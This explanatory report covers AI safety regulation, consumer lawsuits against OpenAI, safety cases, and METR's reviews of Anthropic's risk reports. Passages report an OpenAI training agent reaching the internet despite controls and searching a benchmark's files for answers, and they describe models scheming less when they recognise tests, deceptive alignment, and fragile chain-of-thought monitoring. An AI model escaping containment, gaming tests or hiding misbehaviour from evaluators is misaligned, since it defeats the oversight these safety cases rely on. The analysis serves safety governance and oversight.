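| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million in the version the Senate first passed |
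| Regular review | Who the law covers | Any part of the law, from 2028 | Any part of the law, from 2029 |

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office in the state's financial regulator to carry out the law. The office can write further rules and charge the large developers for its costs. If it finds that companies are leaving something important out of their incident reports, it can require more without a new law. In its yearly report, it can also recommend changes to any part of the act, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

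Illinois's main addition is the audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor the unredacted documents it needs. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

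The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. A framework might let the chief executive release a model whenever he judges the remaining risk acceptable. The auditor can confirm that he made the judgement and that the company recorded it properly, but doesn't have to say whether it was a good one. Anthropic's outside reviewer has the same limit. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the work again next year, so the audit falls somewhat short of independent review. It still improves on California's law, because an auditor with unredacted documents can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which outsiders could otherwise learn only from a leak.

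### How consumer law tests the word "safe"

These laws do little for someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot. For that kind of harm, other states have turned to consumer-protection statutes, which cover chatbots as well as other products. The privacy organisation EPIC said "No law has an AI exemption" when Florida sued OpenAI.

The wording of the law varies by state, but a court usually asks whether a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect the consumer's choices. The state generally doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Courts consider the overall impression, so a company may still be liable for a misleading headline even if it includes a warning in small print. They usually allow vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, because no sensible buyer would rely on them.

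The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) collects examples of OpenAI's marketing. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which is close to puffery. A LinkedIn post about how ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default is more serious, because a parent could reasonably take it to mean that the standard settings will stop a conversation about methods of suicide. If OpenAI knew that those settings often failed and didn't mention it, a court could find the post misleading.

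The engineers' definition of safety is a weak defence under consumer law. It allows a safe product to carry some risk, but the law judges a statement by how reasonable members of the public would understand it. An engineer at OpenAI could call ChatGPT safe in the technical sense and still mislead a parent. This is another reason to name the specific protection rather than call a product safe, as ISO/IEC's guide recommends.

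The complaint also quotes OpenAI's definition of safety, "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". A state would struggle to prove this definition false, because it doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping harm below any particular level.

Consumer laws also forbid unfair practices, even when the company said nothing false. Under the federal standard, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This is close to asking whether a risk is tolerable, except that a judge or jury decides instead of the developer.

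### Florida and eight other states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier called it the first such lawsuit by a state and said OpenAI had ignored internal and external safety warnings. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, weakened users' critical thinking and got children addicted to a program that imitates compassion. Florida also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

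State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists product liability and other injury claims as well as consumer-protection claims. The type of claim affects what Florida could win. Florida seeks an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, which OpenAI could obey by changing its advertisements but not the chatbot. Florida also asks for more than changes to advertising, including a ban on collecting children's data without their parents' consent.

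Florida's evidence is uneven. Its claim that ChatGPT is unreliable cites a study in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had problems. That figure covers several companies' chatbots, and misreporting the news is a different kind of failure from encouraging a suicide. The complaint also quotes bizarre conspiracy theories from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, which proves that such answers occur but not how often. The chat logs connected with a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are potentially much stronger evidence, because a court can read exactly what the chatbot told the user. Florida would still have to answer the argument that the gunman would have acted anyway.

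On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own state court. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Arizona is the only one of them without a Republican attorney general. The others are Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

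OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, and that "no system can be perfect". The last point is fair, since any chatbot with so many users will sometimes fail badly, but it doesn't address the states' allegation that OpenAI knew about serious risks and told the public something else.

OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before then. A judge could decide that ChatGPT needs no further changes because of the new version, but the release doesn't affect whether earlier statements were true when they were made. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers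 off the chatbot until it could offer them a safe one.

### Deaths that the catastrophic-risk laws do not count

Most of the harms in these lawsuits fall outside the three states' definition of catastrophic risk, however many people they affect. The definition requires the deaths to result from a single incident, and 60 suicides after 60 separate conversations would be 60 incidents. If a gunman killed 60 people with a chatbot's advice, that would be a single incident above the threshold, but it would still fall outside the definition because guns are not among the listed weapons and a person, not the model, would commit the murders. A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and still sell a chatbot that is dangerous for a lonely 14-year-old.

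This division of work is sensible as long as nobody mistakes compliance with one kind of law for safety in general. When a chatbot harms individuals, a court can examine chat logs, medical records and advertisements, and an order or a payment can still help later users and some of the victims. There is no such record for an AI-assisted biological attack, and a lawsuit afterwards would help little. For such harms, it makes more sense to impose duties in advance, on a few companies, with less evidence than a court would want.

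The October lawsuits don't keep to this division. Some of the states also complain about the AI agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. SB 53 requires nothing so strict. A judge who granted the request would have to decide what counts as a demonstration, although researchers have no agreed test for alignment. The request is also less connected to consumer law than the rest of the case, because misleading customers is not the main danger from a self-improving model.

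None of the nine states that have sued has a frontier law like those of California, New York or Illinois. New York and California are also using consumer law against OpenAI, but more slowly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of attorneys general had asked OpenAI for information and that the company was cooperating. According to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*, New York and California lead the group, and New York has demanded documents on advertising, user engagement and the treatment of minors. Such an investigation can uncover what OpenAI knew about its safeguards when it advertised them, which is the evidence the states that have sued most need.

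In early December 2026, the October complaints were less than two months old, and their claims were still allegations. Cases of this size usually take years, and nine state courts could reach different conclusions about the same advertisement. Many also end before a verdict. In August, Meta settled similar claims by nearly every state over its social media platforms, agreeing to pay billions of dollars and add protections for children. If OpenAI also settles, the states could get a safer chatbot without any court deciding whether OpenAI was entitled to call the earlier version safe.

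## Safety cases: written arguments that a system is safe enough

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois make a developer publish its rules, but not a step-by-step argument that a particular model is safe under them. A safety case is that argument. It has four parts:

- a claim, such as "this pump will not leak enough fuel to start a fire"
- evidence, such as test results, drawings and maintenance records
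- an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim
- defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the case, and which the authors must either answer or accept as residual risk

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Ten thousand tests of the medicines assistant without an error are evidence, but someone still has to explain why the test questions resemble the ones the public will ask.

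Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. It required them for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The Ministry of Defence also adopted them, and its standard requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In all three industries, the regulator sets a goal and the operator must show how its own installation meets it. This suits equipment that differs from site to site, and it puts the burden of proof on operators, who know the equipment best but also most want it to be judged safe.

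### A safety case for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to answer customers and pay refunds. In its safety case, the shop claims that refunds will not go to the wrong people and that false reports of missing parcels will cost it less than £400 a day. These claims are specific enough to argue for, while "the agent is safe" is too vague. The shop limits the case to the current version of the agent and to orders paid by card.

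| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes to the card that paid for the order | The payment program's code, and 500 failed attempts to redirect a refund | A customer's message could persuade the agent to name another card | Answered |
| False claims cost less than £400 a day | Investigators' checks on 1,000 claims | Some customers lie convincingly | Residual risk |

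Even if a thief completely fools the shop's agent, the agent can't send the thief somebody else's refund, because the payment program is separate, ordinary software that looks up the original card itself and ignores any card number the agent supplies. The shop therefore doesn't need to show that nobody can persuade its agent, which would be difficult because people have often talked chatbots out of their instructions. The 500 attempts confirm that the program behaves as expected from reading its code.

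The shop has no such answer to lying. It receives 300 missing-parcel claims a day, with an average refund of £30. The investigators found that the agent had wrongly paid 30 of the 1,000 claims they checked, or 3%, which comes to £270 a day. A sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of 4%, or £360 a day, so the shop set its limit at £400. Its human staff used to pay 2% of claims wrongly, so the marginal risk is about £90 a day. The shop could demand proof from everyone, but that would mostly inconvenience honest customers. A named manager therefore accepts the loss in writing.

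The manager can reasonably do this because the shop bears the loss. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss, and neither claim in the table covers that case. Someone would have to notice the omission and add a third claim.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of a government-commissioned inquiry, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role.

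Fuel had touched a hot pipe aboard RAF Nimrod XV230. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* recounts that design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed, and that earlier incidents should have been a warning. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, yet the people who wrote it missed the danger. Haddon-Cave called their work "a lamentable job from start to finish". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his conclusion that if they had taken proper care, they would have found the fire risk and the crew would not have died.

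The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record showed how often the fleet had caught fire, but it was poor evidence about whether leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe, which someone could have checked by looking at the aircraft. QinetiQ's review did not correct the safety case either, so a formally independent reviewer is not enough if everyone starts from the same assumption.

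In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". The faults he listed include excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and "audits of process only". The last fault should worry AI companies and legislators, because Anthropic's outside reviewer and Illinois's auditors are also limited to auditing process.

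Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, many of them about clearer responsibility and simpler procedures. According to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the government accepted 80, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". This makes some sense, because a team that has to list what could kill the crew will look for hazards such as hot pipes, rather than for reassurance that the aircraft is safe. The ministry later considered risk cases but rejected them.

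### What AI safety cases lack by older standards

AI researchers took up the method in 2024. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer and colleagues proposed several kinds of argument a developer might make, including that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop the model from causing one, and that the model can be trusted not to try. Britain's AI Security Institute and research groups such as Apollo Research then published outline safety cases covering particular dangers.

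In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compared AI safety cases with practice in older industries. Their main criticism is that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. They argue that an aircraft is fit to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it passed its tests. An AI developer should likewise be able to point to what it left out of the training data, which risky designs it rejected and how it will monitor the model after release.

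Feakins and colleagues found other faults too. One outline supported the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly with evidence, and skipped the argument in between. Clymer and colleagues counted only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal then becomes a hazard only once the damage is that large. The same question can fairly be asked about the 50-death threshold in the state laws. They also reject a suggestion, in a paper from the British institute, that evidence about a company's culture is relevant only to less capable systems. The Nimrod example supports them, because the assumption that made its safety case fail was a matter of culture.

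Their example starts from the claim that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They divide this claim between two hazards: the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing different aims. For each hazard, they make claims about development, deployment and the period after release, and attach evidence to every claim. They draw the whole case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that lets a reader trace any claim to its evidence. About three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation by 2014.

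The weapons hazard shows how the reasoning works. A model can help with weapons because its training data covered the relevant science, and the data is too large for anyone to remove all of that science. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers so that it refuses dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human ratings can also make a model flatter its users, and a named "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept that risk.

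The example is clear, but its evidence comes from published research on various models rather than tests on one real system. It shows what a complete safety case would look like, but not whether any developer could complete one for deceptive alignment.

Feakins and colleagues also want developers to keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers with someone responsible for each, and they want industry bodies to set shared standards, as carmakers have. They recommend deciding when to stop adding safeguards by the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. They offer it as a way to handle the risk of extinction, whose severity looks infinite in an ordinary calculation. But the principle has the same problem as the calculation, because no cost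 is out of proportion to an infinite harm. To apply it, someone has to put a finite value on the disaster or set a maximum probability for it.

The earlier researchers had already answered part of this criticism. Clymer and colleagues focused on release decisions, but wrote that their method could also apply to decisions about whether to continue training. The British institute's researchers discussed steps during development and published a list of open problems, including whether current training encourages deception. They presented several of the cases as "sketches" or "templates", so a missing argument is a less serious flaw than it would be in a case someone had relied on.

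They also have a good reason to rely on tests. An engineer can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear, but nobody can calculate from a training method whether a model will deceive people, so more of the evidence has to come from testing the finished model. This justifies testing finished models heavily, but it doesn't justify leaving how they were developed out of the safety case.

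Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made a different objection in 2025. He argued that writing a case for safety distorts how its writers think, so companies should publish reports on risk instead. Haddon-Cave wanted "Risk Cases" for a similar reason. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence of risk from the start. A good one does, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were also supposed to do this.

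### OpenAI's safety case fails and the company pauses

On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training reached the live internet despite controls meant to keep it offline. OpenAI already had a safety case for its training. The company said the case was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and decided not to resume it. About five days later, it also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

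OpenAI had written the assumption down, so its staff could identify the failed step within days. But they should have treated a gap in the network controls as a defeater beforehand, especially after the Hugging Face break-in that summer.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It had promised to confirm that the gap was closed and to attack the system again in tests. These conditions are sensible, but the company alone decided when it had met them.

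During the pause OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering frontier training. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, had applied its risk assessments to released models and to some internal uses, so the guidelines moved the argument to an earlier stage, as Feakins and colleagues had wanted. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the process works like this:

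1. The team responsible for a training run writes the case. It covers how the training discourages bad behaviour, how OpenAI contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
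4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every related run when a new problem undermines the case.

In November OpenAI set out its safeguards in three stages, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops, and a central command can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This follows the engineers' order of remedies better than the old arrangement did, because OpenAI has removed the connection from the design and uses monitoring as a backup.

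The dissent report is the best feature of the process, because it gives somebody the job of challenging the case. Individual vetoes also help, since one worried reviewer doesn't have to persuade the others. But every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI. The company's Safety and Security Committee and its auditors can examine the cases, while the public learns the results of investigations into serious incidents and what OpenAI improves afterwards. 卜's account doesn't mention a promise to publish the cases. If they stay private, outsiders would learn about a bad assumption only after it had failed, as they did in September. OpenAI could publish each case's main claims and assumptions without revealing how to defeat its controls.

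In October OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had led the writing of earlier AI safety case sketches. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press and say they worked with outside experts within the company's norms. They fear that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side and does not show that anyone has held back an objection. It does identify a risk for the new process, because a dissent report is of little use if its author fears being fired.

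### Safety benchmarks that measure ability

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks described as measuring safety mostly measure how capable a model is.

They collected many models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. A single combination accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

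ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose both lists rank five models in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

Scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge and truthfulness had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. The correlation was much weaker for some other benchmarks, such as those for bias. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were less safe.

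A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be accurate, because more capable models may really give fewer false answers. But the score would then have risen without any safety work, so a developer can't use the rise as evidence that its safety training succeeded. A fairer test would compare the same model with and without that training. The correlation also describes a particular group of models, so researchers would need to recalculate it for the much stronger models of 2026.

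Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks measure something that does not improve automatically with capability. In 2025 they introduced such a benchmark, MASK, which separates honesty from knowledge. The testers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to lie. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty. A truthfulness score in a safety case could therefore support the claim that a model has accurate knowledge, but not that it will answer honestly when it has a reason to lie.

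### Models that recognise tests

Test results support a claim about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) from over 10% to under 1%. The study also found that the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and that they misbehaved less when they thought they were. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

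Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it mistakes 200 in a batch of 1,000 for real work and has only a 13% chance of passing them all (0.99^200). Its successor is just as dangerous but recognises 98% of tests. It mistakes only 20 for real work, so its chance of a perfect score rises to 82% (0.99^20). The developer sees an improvement although nothing has changed for users. The batch is therefore almost useless as evidence about the new model, even though it was useful for the old one.

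IANS reports that in OpenAI's September incident, the agent guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure information online, and then searched the benchmark's own files for the answer. The agent cheated on a test of skill, but a model that can identify a benchmark by name could also hide a dangerous tendency during a safety test. In its guidelines, OpenAI now asks staff to track whether models notice tests and change their behaviour.

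Researchers mostly find out whether a model notices it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Korbak and colleagues write that frontier models have become harder to monitor this way, and that Korbak had worked on finding out why in models of Astra's class. They quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calling this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". So if a new model mentions tests less often, it may be noticing fewer of them, or it may have stopped writing down what it notices. A developer could get better evidence by building tests from real tasks and comparing the results with what monitors find in actual use.

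### When to reopen a safety case

The shop's case for its refund agent was sound on the day the manager signed it. Several events should make the shop look at it again:

- **The system changes.** If the shop lets the agent make bank transfers, the payment program no longer limits refunds to the original card, and the defeater that the shop had answered comes back. A new version of the model also needs new tests.
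- **An assumption turns out to be false**, as OpenAI's did in September, even if nobody suffers any harm.
- **A loss passes the level that someone accepted.** At £410 a day the manager's signature no longer covers the risk.
- **A similar system has an accident or a near miss.** The Nimrod's earlier incidents should have had this effect.
- **The evidence loses its meaning.** The test questions may have leaked, or the model may have begun to recognise them.
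- **The people or the setting change.** Thieves may discover the shop, or it may start selling £2,000 laptops.
- **Too much time passes.** A fixed review date catches slow changes that no single event reveals.

Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens during the review. The shop can go back to having staff approve each refund, which is slow but costs little. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected training runs. Such a pause costs far more, so the people who decide whether a case needs reopening will have a strong reason to say it doesn't.

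## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer does not bear the cost of pausing a company's training, so it has less reason to overlook a failed safety case. METR, which compiled the list of twelve companies' safety frameworks, has usually been the outside reviewer of Anthropic's claims about catastrophic risk. It started as a team at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, and became a separate nonprofit in 2023. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

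### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harm from the model's own misaligned actions rather than human misuse. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found that several supporting claims were weak and needed more analysis and experiments.

METR's main disagreement was over Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could have missed other faults of the same kind. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for a reviewer writing in March, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the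 model. A few weeks without a major incident also reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster, just as 30 years of flying revealed little about that risk for the Nimrod aircraft.

METR (2026) read a copy of the report with five passages that were missing from the public version, so it could judge Anthropic's reasons for removing them. Without such access, nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic removed a passage to protect confidential information or to hide a weak argument.

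In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different claim, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR again agreed with the conclusion but this time thought the report had not shown it to be true. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

Much of Anthropic's argument relied on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before that. This objection turned out to matter more than those about the survey.

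METR published each of these reviews in two versions because it expected Anthropic to update the public reports. It advised readers to use the earlier version, which covers the report as METR first received it. This is good practice because a reader who sees only the corrected report can't tell how well the company argued on its own.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and internal systems. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made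 its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version that took effect in July applies this threshold only if Anthropic observes, or expects, progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

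The threshold is an early warning. If AI doubles the pace of progress, everyone who has to keep up with it, from safety researchers to legislators, has half as long to prepare for each new level of ability. Crossing the threshold also triggers Anthropic's promises to delay a "highly capable" model, though these are weak when a close competitor is careless.

METR read a private version of the August report that was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly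 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this. If the 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2, which would be very precise for a measurement of this kind, the chance that the true figure was above two would be about 44%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but a reader of "not yet" would be unlikely to guess that the company considered it a real possibility. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had welcomed the August report, presuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Such a reader would want to know that there was doubt about whether the company had reached its own warning level.

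METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold measures how fast the models are improving, and a model can speed up research without yet being able to cause a catastrophe.

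### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a longer study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

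The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's method of combining many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The real uncertainty is wider than the interval because, as Brinsa explains, the interval allows only for errors in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

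Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The finding covers well-specified tasks, whose results people can easily grade. It may not apply to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run.

Outsiders could not have reached this estimate from public information. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Scores for unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain. METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline. It did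 not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus on the cause.

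### How staff can be twelve times faster

METR also reported informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic improving its models only twice as fast.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, shows how both figures could be roughly right. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, the total was two. For the total to reach four while compute still contributes one, methods must improve three times as fast to contribute the other three.

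Better methods in turn require both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

progress in methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If compute stays the same and progress grows with the square root of labour, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gets a figure between four and nine under a range of assumptions. The figure then rises to perhaps ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

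The match with the staff's answer of 12 doesn't prove much. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in May it had criticised Anthropic for relying on a more formal survey than this one. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain. But the calculation does show that staff who feel 12 times faster aren't necessarily deluded, even if models are improving only twice as fast.

### Had the models crossed the threshold?

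Based on METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, it seemed to Cotra in early November that the company had already crossed the threshold. The policy's wording supports this view, because crossing the threshold only requires that Anthropic *expect* progress at twice the old rate and that automation be a plausible cause. An estimate of 80% is easily enough to make automation a plausible cause.

Whether progress has doubled depends on the earlier rate used for comparison. METR's baseline period included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the fastest rate the company had sustained. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times becomes about 1.6 times.

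Anthropic's public statement in August used another comparison: how much AI had sped up the work. METR's October figures put progress at 1.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.18, and AI would have multiplied it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. So Anthropic could truthfully have written that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research even if overall progress had nearly doubled and the threshold was close. An ordinary reader would not notice the difference between AI's contribution and overall progress. A company that reports on a threshold should give its estimate, the range and the comparison rate, and say whether it believes it has crossed the threshold.

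By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in stock market listing documents that Cotra quotes. This is considerably more informative than its earlier "not yet". The change came a few days after METR's stay ended and just before METR published, so METR's questions may have influenced it, but Anthropic may also have reached this view from its own data or on its lawyers' advice.

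### Access, vetoes and redactions

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. "Employee-like" somewhat overstates METR's access for the study published in November, since Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems.

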